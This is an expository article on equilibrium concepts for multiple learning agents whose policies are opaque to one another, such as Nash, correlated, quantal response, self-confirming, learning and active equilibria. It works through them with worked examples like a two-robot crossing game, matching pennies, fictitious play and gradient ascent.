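# Equilibrium Behaviour of Multiple Learned AI Agents with Opaque Policies

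## What does it mean for learned agents to be in equilibrium?

In multi-agent learning, a branch of machine learning, several systems learn while acting in the same environment. Each system receives a numerical payoff that depends on what all the systems do, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that payoff. This process may settle at an equilibrium, which in game theory, the mathematical study of interdependent choices, is a combination of behaviours where no system could gain by changing its own behaviour alone.

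The subject matters in practice because AI systems increasingly interact with one another. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) pointed to groups of agents that already traded million-dollar assets and recommended actions to military commanders, and they expected such groups to be used next in energy management and transport. They listed several factors that can make these groups fail, including private information and the feedback loops that arise when systems adapt to one another.

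In this literature, an agent is a system that takes actions and learns from the results. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action, or into probabilities over actions. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) separates the policy from the learning algorithm, the procedure that updates the policy from experience. For most agents of any complexity, the policy is a neural network, and learning changes its weights.

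### Two robots at a crossing

Suppose two delivery robots, A and B, reach a narrow crossing at the same moment. Each must either Yield or Go, and neither can wait to see what the other does. The table gives their payoffs, with robot A's first.

| | B yields | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **A goes** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this game chicken, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses it with the same numbers. A best response is a policy that earns an agent the most, given what the others do. If B yields, A earns 6 by yielding and 7 by going, so A's best response is Go. If B goes, A earns 2 by yielding and 0 by going, so A's best response is Yield. The same holds for B with the roles exchanged.

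A Nash equilibrium is a set of independently chosen strategies in which each is a best response to the others. Two cells of the table are equilibria: A goes while B yields, and B goes while A yields. The other two are not, because either robot would gain 2 by yielding when both go, and either would gain 1 by going when both yield. Yet the robots' combined payoff is 12 when both yield and only 9 in either equilibrium.

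So far each robot has used a pure strategy, which always picks one action. A mixed strategy picks among actions with fixed probabilities, and the crossing game has a third equilibrium in which both robots mix. Let p be the probability that B yields. A will randomise in equilibrium only if its two actions earn the same, because otherwise it would do better to drop the worse one:

6p + 2(1 − p) = 7p

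The left side is A's expected payoff from yielding, and the right side is its expected payoff from going. The two are equal when p = 2/3. By symmetry, A also yields with probability 2/3, so on average each robot earns 7 × 2/3 = 14/3, or about 4.67, and the two collide at one crossing in nine.

In this calculation, B's probability of yielding depends only on A's payoffs, not on B's own. If A's reward for going alone rose from 7 to 8, B's probability of yielding would fall to p = 1/2. A's own probabilities would not change, and A would earn 4, which is less than before. A robot without access to the other's payoffs therefore cannot calculate its own part of the mixed equilibrium.

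The robots in this equilibrium randomise independently. If both could observe a traffic light, they could base their choices on the same signal, which would allow another kind of solution, the correlated equilibrium.

### Nash's theorem and its approximate version

Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match, and the second wins 1 from the first if they differ. Whatever the two coins show, the loser would have done better to show the other side. The only equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time, and both then average zero. Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The crossing game is general-sum, since the robots' interests partly agree.

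Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many pure strategies, has at least one equilibrium once mixed strategies are allowed. The proof maps each combination of strategies to the set of combinations in which every player best-responds to the original one. An equilibrium is a combination that belongs to its own set. Any blend of two best responses is also a best response, so each set has no gaps. Payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities, so best responses remain best responses in the limit. Given these two properties, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some combination belongs to its own set.

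A graph of the crossing game shows this, with A's probability of yielding on one axis and B's on the other. A does best to always yield when B yields less than two-thirds of the time, and to always go when B yields more often. At exactly two-thirds, every probability is equally good for A, so the graph of A's best responses is an unbroken step. B's graph is the same step turned on its side, and the two cross at three points, which are the three equilibria. Without randomisation, each step would lose the segment joining its two levels. In matching pennies, the two graphs would then not meet, so there would be no equilibrium.

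The finiteness condition matters because games in which an action can be any number, such as a price, may have no equilibrium. The proof also does not provide a practical method for finding an equilibrium. Nash observed that each player earns the same payoff in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, but that this need not hold in other games. At the crossing, for example, A may earn 7, 2 or 14/3, depending on the equilibrium.

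A trained network will rarely settle on a probability of exactly two-thirds, so work on learning usually relies on a looser condition. Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, define an ε-equilibrium of a two-player game as a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by changing its own. Suppose both robots yield with probability 0.7. Yielding then earns 4.8, going earns 4.9, and the mixture earns 4.83. Either robot could gain at most 0.07 by changing its strategy, so the pair is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.07. If both robots always yield, ε must be at least 1. The size of ε is meaningful only relative to the scale of the payoffs. Foster and Young rescale all payoffs to lie between zero and one for convenience of computation, which would make these two values 0.01 and about 0.14.

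### Choosing a whole policy

In the textbook version of the crossing game, each robot picks one action, once. Training instead selects a policy, which the robot uses in thousands of crossings. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines Nash equilibrium over policies: no agent could raise its expected total payoff, with later payoffs discounted, by switching to another policy. The number of alternative policies grows quickly with the number of situations a robot distinguishes. With twenty kinds of crossing and a fixed action in each, a robot has more than a million possible deterministic policies.

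Policies can also depend on the past, and this changes which behaviour can be an equilibrium. Suppose each robot's policy is to yield until the other robot goes, and always go from then on, and that a payoff loses a tenth of its value with each crossing of delay. If both robots follow this policy, they yield for ever and each collects a discounted total of 60. A robot that goes at the first crossing collects 7 and can earn no more than 2 at each later crossing, for a discounted total of at most 25. Deviating later never raises the total above 60. The two policies are therefore in equilibrium and produce mutual yielding at every crossing, even though mutual yielding is not an equilibrium of a single crossing.

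If both robots instead had a policy of yielding whatever happens, an observer would still see them yield at every crossing. But they would not be in equilibrium, since either could gain by going. The two cases differ only in how each robot would react to an event that never occurs. A record of behaviour, however long, may therefore not be enough to determine whether a group of agents is in equilibrium.

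Training also searches only among the policies that a given method can represent, and the theoretical best response may lie outside that set. For example, Garrido-Merchán notes that methods that always output one definite action cannot represent the equilibrium of matching pennies, however long they train.

### The moving target

If every other agent's policy stays fixed, the remaining agent has an ordinary single-agent learning problem, whose solution is a best response to those policies. Garrido-Merchán states this as an exact result, but adds that the other policies never stay fixed when agents learn simultaneously.

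Suppose both robots at the crossing begin by yielding nine times in ten. Going earns 6.3 on average and yielding 5.6, so both learning algorithms shift towards Go. By the time each robot yields only half the time, going earns 3.5 and yielding earns 4. Yielding is now the better action because the other robot's policy has changed, even though the crossing and its payoffs have not. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate this moving-target problem with rock-paper-scissors, where paper beats an opponent that always plays rock, but only until that opponent adapts. They say the effect is stronger the less the agents know about one another's policies.

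In *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, Young (2007) traces the difficulty to a loop in which "the act of learning changes the object to be learned." As a result, an agent's expected payoff can change while its own policy stays the same, which Lin and colleagues express formally. The loop also affects the many learning methods that reuse old experience, because in a group that experience came from a combination of policies that no longer exists.

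Learned agents are in equilibrium when no agent's next improvement step would change anything, so learning could stop there. The agents may or may not reach such a point. Freezing an agent's weights after training also stops its policy from changing, but a frozen policy with a memory still acts differently after different histories. Another agent learning to interact with it cannot see the contents of that memory.

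### Three kinds of ignorance

"Not knowing the other agents" can mean at least three things, and theorems about learning depend on which of them holds.

An agent may not know the other agents' payoffs. The rules of chess and poker specify them, but a seller in a market can usually only guess at a rival's costs. Young regards this ignorance as the realistic case, and thinks a player can be expected to know at most a range in which the other's payoffs lie. Foster and Young adopt the term *uncoupled* for a learning rule that does not use the opponent's payoffs.

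An agent may also lack access to the others' policies. A policy is opaque if other agents cannot read it and can judge it only by the behaviour they observe. Neural networks are opaque almost by construction. Lin and colleagues argue that even sharing the weights would help little, because a network has millions of them, many different sets of weights can encode the same behaviour, and feeding one network's weights into another takes a great deal of computation and is poorly defined.

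Finally, an agent may lack a record of what the others did. A robot with a camera can see whether another robot yielded, but one that logs only its own delays can't, and it may have no sign that the other robot exists. Foster and Young call learning rules *radically uncoupled* if they use neither the opponent's payoffs nor its actions.

The three can occur in almost any combination. Two robots from one manufacturer might have full information about each other's payoffs and record every crossing, but have no access to each other's networks. From here on, the policies are opaque, while access to payoffs and past actions varies from case to case.

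Nash equilibrium depends only on whether any agent could gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs, so agents can be in equilibrium without any of them being able to tell. Foster and Young note that players who don't know each other's payoffs may find an equilibrium, fail to recognise it and move away again.

### Existence, arrival and selection

Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, but it does not guarantee that learning agents will reach one. That depends on their learning rules as well as the game. Garrido-Merchán describes Nash equilibrium as a good consistency condition but a bad target for convergence.

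"Reaching" equilibrium also needs a definition. In matching pennies, a player that shows heads for a hundred rounds and then tails for a hundred matches the equilibrium frequencies overall, but an opponent that noticed the pattern could win nearly every round. Foster and Young therefore require behaviour to be close to equilibrium in each period, while others accept long-run averages. Young lists an even weaker definition, in which only the average payoffs approach those of some equilibrium.

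A third question is which equilibrium the agents reach, which matters when agents from separate training runs meet. Suppose that in one run of the crossing example, robot A learns to go and robot B learns to yield, while in a second run they learn the reverse. Each run has converged to a Nash equilibrium in which the robots earn 9 in total. If A from the first run then meets B from the second at a crossing, both go and both earn nothing, although each is playing a best response to the partner it trained with. Garrido-Merchán makes the same point with agents that must send matching symbols, and recommends pairing agents from separate runs as a test, since the payoffs within each run do not reveal the problem.

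## Which equilibrium concepts suit agents that cannot see each other's policies?

Nash equilibrium rests on assumptions that trained agents often break. It assumes that agents randomise independently and respond to each other without error. It also requires each response to be best against what the others would actually do, including in situations that never arise, and it treats policies as fixed, although learning keeps changing them. Economists and computer scientists have relaxed each of these assumptions, and the resulting concepts differ in how much an agent must know about policies it cannot see.

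### Correlated equilibrium

In 1974 Robert Aumann proposed correlated equilibrium, which lets agents base their actions on related signals. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines it with a mediator that draws a combination of actions from a joint distribution and privately recommends one action to each agent. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if every agent does best by following each recommendation, provided that the others follow theirs. Let q(a, b) be the probability that the mediator recommends a to robot A and b to robot B, and let u(a, b) be A's payoff. A's condition is

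Σ_b q(a, b) · [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0, for every recommendation a and every alternative a′

and B must satisfy the same condition with the roles exchanged.

Suppose the mediator at the crossing picks (Yield, Yield), (Yield, Go) and (Go, Yield) with probability 1/3 each. If A receives Go, it can infer that B received Yield. Going then earns 7 and yielding earns 6, so A goes. If A receives Yield, B is equally likely to yield or to go. Yielding earns (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and going earns (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, so A yields. The same holds for B by symmetry. Each robot earns (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 on average, compared with 14/3 in the mixed equilibrium, and the two never collide.

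The mediator can do slightly better by picking (Yield, Yield) half the time and each of the other two pairs a quarter of the time, which gives each robot 5.25 on average. With these probabilities, a robot told to yield earns an average of 14/3 whether it yields or goes. If (Yield, Yield) were any more likely, a robot told to yield would earn more by going, so it would ignore the recommendation.

Moulin and Vial introduced a weaker version, coarse correlated equilibrium, in 1978. Here an agent must choose before it receives a recommendation: it either follows whatever comes or commits to one fixed action. The condition for A becomes

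Σ_a Σ_b q(a, b) · [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0, for every fixed action a′

At the crossing the two definitions coincide, because committing to Yield changes a robot's behaviour only when its recommendation is Go. With three actions they can differ. Hartline gives a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a loss scores -1 and a tie scores -6 for both players. Suppose the mediator picks (scissors, paper) or (paper, scissors) with equal probability. A player that follows the mediator averages zero. Committing to rock also averages zero, while committing to paper averages -3.5 and committing to scissors averages -2.5, because of the ties. The distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player that receives paper knows that its opponent will show scissors, and would rather show rock, so the distribution is not a correlated equilibrium.

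Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Since every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, it also has the other two. Correlated equilibria are easier to find than Nash equilibria. One can be calculated by linear programming, and agents that keep their regret low reach a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium, depending on the type of regret. In two-player zero-sum games, however, correlation cannot change either player's average payoff.

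The main attraction for opaque agents is that each needs to know little about the others. Robot A needs to know its own payoffs and estimate how often B yields after each signal A receives. It can make that estimate from a record of past crossings, without access to B's network.

### Correlation without a mediator

Anything that influences several agents can serve as the mediator. The simplest case is a public signal. If both robots see a light that favours A half the time and B half the time, they never collide, and each earns 4.5, less than the 14/3 each would earn by mixing independently. No public signal can give both robots 5 at a single crossing, because a robot that knew both were about to yield would go. The mediator's scheme works because a robot that receives Yield can't tell what the other received.

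*Learning Efficient Correlated Equilibria* (Borowski, 2015) presents a learning algorithm that uses a common random signal. If all agents use the algorithm, they reach the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff with high probability. This guarantee covers only the joint distribution of actions, so an agent with a different algorithm might still gain by responding to finer details of the signal.

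A shared history can also coordinate agents. Two robots that remember who went last can take turns, which again gives each an average of 4.5. They could also average 5 by rotating through the mediator's three pairs. Borowski notes that such a cycle can match the frequencies of a correlated equilibrium even though the agents are not playing that equilibrium at any given moment. This makes the cycle fragile at the crossing, because a robot that has recognised the pattern would go whenever both were due to yield.

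Common training data could have a similar effect. If two robots learned from recordings in which the vehicle on the right goes first, their positions at the crossing would act as the signal. But two copies of one model that receive the same input have the same probability of yielding. If they also share a random seed, their actions are perfectly correlated, but they either both yield or both go, and neither outcome is an equilibrium. The copies need some difference in their inputs, such as direction of travel, to decide which of them goes.

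Agents must also interpret a signal the same way. Robots trained separately may have learned opposite meanings for a green light, so they can still collide. However, a convention about lights may be easier to standardise than a policy.

### Quantal response equilibrium

People in experiments do not always choose the action with the highest expected payoff, and their mistakes are more common when they cost little. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, built this pattern into an equilibrium concept and fitted it to experimental data. In a quantal response equilibrium, better actions are only more likely. The most common version, called logit, gives each action the probability

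P(a) = exp(λ · U(a)) / Σ_a′ exp(λ · U(a′))

where U(a) is the action's expected payoff given how the others behave. The number λ measures precision. At λ = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as λ grows it chooses the best action almost always. Because the others' errors affect U, all the agents' probabilities must satisfy the formula together. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such a solution exists and that it approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors vanish.

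At the crossing with λ = 1, each robot yields with probability 0.571 and otherwise goes, even though yielding has the higher average payoff (4.28, against 4.00 for going). They collide at more than one crossing in six, compared with one in nine in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

The two concepts also give different predictions when payoffs change. If A's reward for going alone rises from 7 to 8, B yields less often in the mixed Nash equilibrium and A's behaviour stays the same. In the logit equilibrium with λ = 1, A's probability of yielding falls from 0.57 to 0.25 and B's rises from 0.57 to 0.78. A goes more often because its reward for going alone is higher, and B yields more often to avoid collisions.

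The logit formula is the softmax function, which many neural networks use to turn scores into probabilities. Many policies sample from those probabilities, so they still choose inferior actions some of the time. If training makes an agent maximise its expected payoff plus 1/λ times its policy's entropy, a measure of randomness, its best response is exactly the logit formula. The formula fits other networks less well because their scores need not be proportional to expected payoffs. A language model's scores, for instance, partly reflect which words were common in its training text. Some learning rules also become more precise with time. The exponential weights algorithm that Hartline describes applies a softmax to each action's total past payoff, so it eventually becomes almost certain to choose an action with a small but steady advantage per round.

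Quantal response equilibrium is too flexible if the errors can follow any distribution, because it can then match any behaviour in a single game. The chapter *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games* imposes four axioms on the response functions, including that better actions must be more likely. It uses asymmetric matching pennies to show that the axioms strongly restrict the predictions even without the logit formula.

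### Self-confirming equilibrium

An agent that learns about others only from their behaviour cannot learn how they would react to events that never happen. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, proposed a concept that allows for this. Each agent's strategy must be a best response to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs must be correct about everything that happens during play but may be wrong about anything else. According to Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Battigalli had independently introduced the same idea in 1987 as "conjectural equilibrium".

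Suppose both robots always yield, but each wrongly believes that the other has the retaliating policy described earlier, which goes forever after a single provocation. Each expects to lose by going, so neither goes, and neither sees anything that contradicts its belief. The two policies therefore form a self-confirming equilibrium. They are not a Nash equilibrium, because either robot would actually gain by going.

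In this example the robots behave as they would in the Nash equilibrium in which both really would retaliate. With three agents, behaviour may not match any Nash equilibrium. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) analyses a game in which agents 1 and 2 can each keep or break an arrangement. If both keep it, each of the three agents gets 1. If either breaks it, agent 3 must choose left or right without knowing which of them broke it. Left gives 3 to agent 1 and nothing to agent 2, and right does the reverse.

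If agent 1 expects agent 3 to choose right and agent 2 expects left, both keep the arrangement. Agent 3 then never has to choose, so the others never discover that their expectations conflict. No Nash equilibrium has this outcome. Agent 1 gains by breaking the arrangement if the probability of left is above 1/3, and agent 2 gains if it is below 2/3, so at least one of them would always gain. Knowing another agent's payoffs can partly make up for not knowing its policy. Dekel and colleagues point out that knowing agent 3's payoffs could settle the disagreement. If agents 1 and 2 both knew that agent 3 always earns more from right, agent 2 would break the arrangement.

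False beliefs of this kind can last because they discourage the action that would expose them. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, illustrate this with two countries that grant monopolies to foreign investors. Occasionally one country refuses, and the investor moves everything to the other. An economist with these data would estimate that a country's welfare is 3.3 with monopolies and zero without them. Although the data contain plenty of variation, they never include a case where both countries refuse. In that case, the investor would stay and welfare would be 4 in each country.

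Fudenberg and Levine cite results in which enough experimentation rules out outcomes like the three-agent one. They add that reinforcement learners, which track only the rewards of their actions, can behave very similarly to agents with explicit beliefs. For such a learner, a false belief is a poor estimate of the reward from an action it has stopped trying. Training usually includes some exploration, but early experiments show only how the other agents reacted at the time, and their policies may have changed since. *Learning and Selfconfirming Equilibria in Network Games* (2018) finds that when adaptive learners settle down, they reach a self-confirming equilibrium, which is not necessarily a Nash equilibrium.

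Which outcomes are self-confirming also depends on how much the agents observe. If the robots recorded only collisions, both could yield at every crossing while each believed that the other always went. A robot that also recorded its payoffs would notice that it was earning 6 instead of the 2 it expected. Formenti proves more generally that more informative feedback shrinks the set of self-confirming outcomes. In the standard theory, every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, so every finite game has a self-confirming equilibrium. Formenti shows that a mixed Nash equilibrium may not be self-confirming when agents are cautious because they suspect that all their models of the others are wrong.

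### Learning equilibrium

A company that deploys a learning robot chooses its learning algorithm and only indirectly its final policy, and a rival may choose a different algorithm. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, therefore argued that the algorithms themselves should be in equilibrium. Most earlier work had examined the outcome when every agent uses the same algorithm, without considering whether a designer would do better to switch.

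Let U(M, σ, τ) be A's long-run average payoff in game M when A uses algorithm σ and B uses τ. The pair is a learning equilibrium if

U(M, σ′, τ) ≤ U(M, σ, τ), for every possible game M and every alternative algorithm σ′

and the same holds for B. The algorithms must satisfy this in every possible game because the designers do not know in advance which one their agents will face. Brafman and Tennenholtz also defined an *efficient* version, in which the agents quickly earn about as much as in a Nash equilibrium and any deviation quickly stops being profitable.

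Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that an efficient learning equilibrium exists for repeated games if the agents can see each other's actions and payoffs. At the crossing, the robots would use the first four encounters to try all four combinations of actions. They would then calculate the Nash equilibria and use a shared rule to pick one, such as the one where A goes and B yields. If B departed from this plan, A would keep B's payoff as low as possible by always going. B could then earn at most 2, which it was already earning, so it has nothing to gain by departing. A can detect a departure by comparing B's actions with the plan, without reading B's algorithm.

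Hidden payoffs can make such an equilibrium impossible. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe two games that look identical to A because A's own payoffs are the same in both. The only equilibrium gives A 1 and B 500 in the first game, and A 6 and B 9 in the second. In the second game, B can act as if it were playing the first. A can't tell the difference and responds as it would in the first game, so B gets 10 instead of 9 and A gets 1 instead of 6. For opaque agents, hidden payoffs are a more serious obstacle than hidden policies, because B misrepresents its payoffs and its actions are consistent with the false ones.

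The problem does not arise in some kinds of game. If the agents always receive identical payoffs, an efficient learning equilibrium exists even when each agent sees only its own actions and payoffs. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2012), in *Robust Learning Equilibrium*, found learning equilibria for repeated auctions in which bidders see only the winning bid and how many bidders submitted it. These equilibria also survive a finite period of mistakes by the agents or false reports from the auction system.

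Monitoring becomes harder when the agents are neural networks that change gradually. In *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, Clifton and Riché constructed an equilibrium for agents that can verify whether their counterpart is following a cooperative algorithm. For agents that cannot verify this, they used a statistical test of whether the counterpart's actions fitted a cooperative learner better than an unrestricted one. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation, agents using this test learned to cooperate with copies of themselves. Against an ordinary learner, they punished defections, and both sides ended up defecting. The experiment tested only a few opponents, so other algorithms may be able to exploit the test.

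### Active equilibrium

An agent's actions also become training data for the others, so it can influence what they learn. Earlier methods for exploiting this accounted for only a limited number of future policy updates. *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) proposed active equilibrium for agents that care about where learning eventually leads. Each agent chooses an initial policy and an update rule, which determines how experience changes the policy. The agents are in active equilibrium if none can raise its long-run average payoff by changing either. Unlike a learning equilibrium, an active equilibrium has to hold only in the game being played. The policies may keep cycling for ever.

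*Game-Theoretical Perspectives on Active Equilibria* (Kim, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) compares active equilibrium with Nash equilibrium in small games. In one game, two agents want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. When they match, the agent who prefers that choice earns 2 and the other earns 1. Update rules that make them alternate between the two choices give each agent 1.5 on average, compared with 2/3 in the mixed Nash equilibrium. The paper concludes that active equilibrium is the better target for multi-agent learning.

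However, their comparison covers only Nash equilibria in which policies ignore the past. Agents that remember the previous round can alternate in an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, just as the retaliating robots can sustain mutual yielding. Much of the reported advantage therefore comes from letting behaviour depend on history.

It is easy to show that a repeated finite game has an active equilibrium, since agents that play a Nash equilibrium and never update are also in active equilibrium. Existence is less certain when actions change the state of the environment. Brafman and Tennenholtz note that general existence results for Nash equilibrium with average payoffs are lacking in that setting. Finding a good active equilibrium also takes a lot of computation, because the search covers learning processes as well as policies. Kim and colleagues' practical method searches only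 for a fixed policy, and it has to infer the other agents' update rules from their past actions.

The second column of the table lists what an agent would need in order to check that its own behaviour is a best response, or close to one.

| Concept | What each agent must know | Is existence guaranteed? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated equilibrium | Its own payoffs, and how the others tend to act after each signal it receives | Yes, in finite games | Agents need related signals and must interpret them compatibly |
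| Coarse correlated equilibrium | Its own payoffs, and how often the others take each combination of actions | Yes, in finite games | An agent may have to make a move that it knows will lose |
| Quantal response equilibrium | A rough estimate of what each of its actions earns | Yes, in finite games | Predictions depend on the assumed form and size of the errors |
| Self-confirming equilibrium | Its own payoffs, and whatever it observes during play | Yes, in finite games, under the standard theory | One experiment may expose a false belief and end the equilibrium |
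| Learning equilibrium | The algorithm it expects the others to use, and enough about their behaviour to detect departures | For the efficient version, yes in repeated games if actions and payoffs are visible, but not always if payoffs are hidden | Designers must agree on algorithms and punishments in advance |
| Active equilibrium | The others' update rules, or good estimates of them | Yes in repeated finite games, but not in general when actions change the state | The search must cover whole learning processes |

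## Can agents learn a mixed equilibrium by responding to one another?

The only equilibrium in matching pennies is mixed. To learn it, two agents must reach particular probabilities and then keep them, and simple learning rules often fail to do one or the other. It is also unclear what a mixed strategy would be for a machine, since many trained networks always give the same output for the same input.

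### What a mixed strategy means for a machine

The most literal reading of a mixed strategy is that the agent randomises. For example, a robot's network assigns probability 2/3 to Yield, and its software draws a random number at each crossing to choose the action.

A mixed strategy can also describe a population. A manufacturer could ship a fleet in which two-thirds of the robots always yield and the rest always go. A stranger that meets a random member of the fleet faces the same odds as if it had met a single robot that randomised in those proportions. The two cases differ if the stranger meets the same robot twice, because a robot from the fleet will repeat what it did the first time. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) uses the population interpretation in its example of imperfectly rational drivers who meet at a traffic stop and play chicken.

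On a third reading, the probabilities describe another agent's uncertainty. Robot A may follow a fixed rule, and 2/3 is simply the best forecast B can make of it. John Harsanyi showed in 1973 how fixed rules can produce the probabilities of a mixed equilibrium. Suppose each robot at the crossing gets a small bonus t for going, which depends on how urgent its delivery is. The bonus is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 0.1, and each robot knows only its own. If B yields with probability q, A earns 6q + 2(1 − q) by yielding and 7q + t by going, so it goes whenever t is above 2 − 3q. If both robots use the same cut-off, then

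q = (2 − 3q) / 0.1, which gives q = 2/3.1 ≈ 0.645

Each robot now has a single best action at every crossing, except when t falls exactly on the cut-off, yet each appears to yield at random about 64.5% of the time. As the range of the bonus shrinks, q approaches 2/3, its value in the mixed equilibrium. Game theorists call this construction purification, and Harsanyi proved that it approximates every mixed equilibrium of almost every finite game.

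A trained network often resembles Harsanyi's robots. It may respond to its battery level, its parcel queue or the noise in its camera, none of which the other robot can see. A deterministic policy that depends on these hidden inputs looks like a weighted coin to the other robot. This holds only if the two robots' hidden inputs are independent and neither robot can predict the other's. If B learns that A always goes when it is late for a pickup, and B can tell when A is late, A's policy no longer looks mixed to B.

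### The indifference problem

When the second player in matching pennies shows heads half the time, the first averages zero whatever it does. It could show heads 60% of the time, or always, and lose nothing until the second player responded. In any mixed equilibrium, the actions an agent mixes all earn it the same, so its own payoff gives it no reason to keep its exact probabilities. Purification breaks the tie, but it does not explain how agents would learn the right cut-offs.

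*NashDreamer* (2026) reports that REINFORCE, a standard method that makes rewarded actions more likely, drifted away from the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors even when the policy started exactly there. Each update relies on a limited sample of games, so chance moves the probabilities, and no difference in payoff moves them back. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for being random, slowed the drift but did not prevent it. The bonus also kept REINFORCE from settling on the right actions in a small card game whose equilibrium is pure.

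### Best responses and fictitious play

The simplest way to respond to another agent is to play the best response to its last action. In matching pennies, this makes the players cycle. If both show heads, the second player switches to tails and the first follows. The second then switches back to heads and the first follows again, so after four rounds they are back where they began.

At the crossing, the result depends on timing. If both robots start by yielding and update together, they alternate between both going and both yielding, for an average payoff of 3 each. If they update in turn, the first to update goes and the other has no reason to change, so they reach a pure equilibrium. Updating in turn works because the crossing is a potential game, meaning that whenever one robot switches, a single shared number changes by exactly as much as that robot's payoff. The number is 0 when both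 yield, 1 when exactly one goes and −1 when both go. Each switch that improves a robot's payoff raises the number, which can't exceed 1, so the improvements must stop. Matching pennies has no such number, because its improving switches lead back to where they started.

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, gives the agents a longer memory. Each agent assumes that the other has a fixed mixed strategy, estimates that strategy from past actions, and plays a best response to the estimate. Kara and Başar (2025), in *Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)*, write the estimate after round k as

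π̂(k) = π̂(k − 1) + α(k) · [e(k) − π̂(k − 1)]

where e(k) puts all the probability on the action that the other agent has just taken, and α(k) is a step size. With α(k) = 1/k, the estimate is the plain frequency of each action so far. The agent needs its own payoffs and a record of the other's actions, but neither the other's payoffs nor its policy, so the rule is available to opaque agents.

Suppose both players of matching pennies start with heads and choose heads whenever they are indifferent. The first player then shows heads 3 times, tails 7 times, heads 11 times, and so on, with each run four rounds longer than the last. The frequencies approach one-half. After 5,050 rounds, the first player has shown heads 49% of the time. But it has shown tails in each of the last 199 rounds, so its current play is easy to exploit.

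Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies in fictitious play converge to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. According to Kara and Başar, they also converge in potential games and in zero-sum games with many agents, provided that each agent's payoff is a sum of separate two-way interactions. With many agents, the number of action combinations also becomes a problem, since five agents with three actions each have 243. If payoffs depend only on how many of the others take each action, an agent's payoff table needs only 45 entries. Kara and Başar prove that a version of fictitious play that tracks only these counts still converges in zero-sum games whose payoffs are sums of two-way interactions.

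Outside such classes, even the frequencies may never settle. Lloyd Shapley found the standard example in the early 1960s. Each player picks 1, 2 or 3. The first player earns 1 if the numbers match. The second earns 1 if its number is one below the first player's, with 3 counting as one below 1. All other payoffs are zero. In the only equilibrium, both players pick each number a third of the time and earn 1/3 on average.

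If both players start with 1 and change only when another number is strictly better, fictitious play moves through six combinations in a fixed order. It stays at them for 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19 and 29 rounds in turn, and these runs keep growing by roughly half each time. Each run is long enough to change the overall frequencies substantially: the first player has picked 1 in 7% of the first 45 rounds and in 64% of the first 118. In matching pennies, by contrast, the runs become short relative to the whole history. The players still earn more together than in equilibrium, because exactly one of them wins each round and their combined payoff therefore averages 1 rather than 2/3.

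### Gradient ascent

Neural networks learn in small steps, each of which moves the policy in the direction that raises its expected payoff fastest. In matching pennies, let a be the first player's probability of heads minus 1/2, and b the second player's. The first player's expected payoff is 4ab and the second's is −4ab. The slope for the first player is therefore 4b, and for the second it is −4a. If both take a step of size h at the same time, their new values are

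a′ = a + 4hb

b′ = b − 4ha

Squaring and adding these makes the cross terms cancel:

a′² + b′² = (1 + 16h²)(a² + b²)

Every step takes the players further from the equilibrium, however small h is. With h = 0.05, the squared distance grows by 4% per step. Going from a distance of 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the squared distance by 25, which takes about 82 steps, and the players circle the equilibrium about two and a half times in the process. With h = 0.025, the same increase takes about 320 steps. If the players update in turn, they keep circling the equilibrium without spiralling outwards or reaching it.

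The players' average probabilities along this path are much closer to equilibrium than their probabilities at any one step. Suppose the players start by showing heads with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. After 82 steps, these probabilities are 0.06 and 0.73, and an opponent that knew the first player's current probability could earn 0.89 per round. Averaged over the 82 steps, however, the probabilities are 0.49 and 0.47. Since each step changes a by 4hb, the average of b over T steps equals the total change in a divided by 4hT. If a stays bounded, this average must shrink toward zero as T grows.

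A developer who controls the training can play the average strategy by saving a copy of the network after every step and drawing one at random before each game. This implements the population interpretation of a mixed strategy. The average gives little protection to agents that keep learning after deployment, because they expose their current policies.

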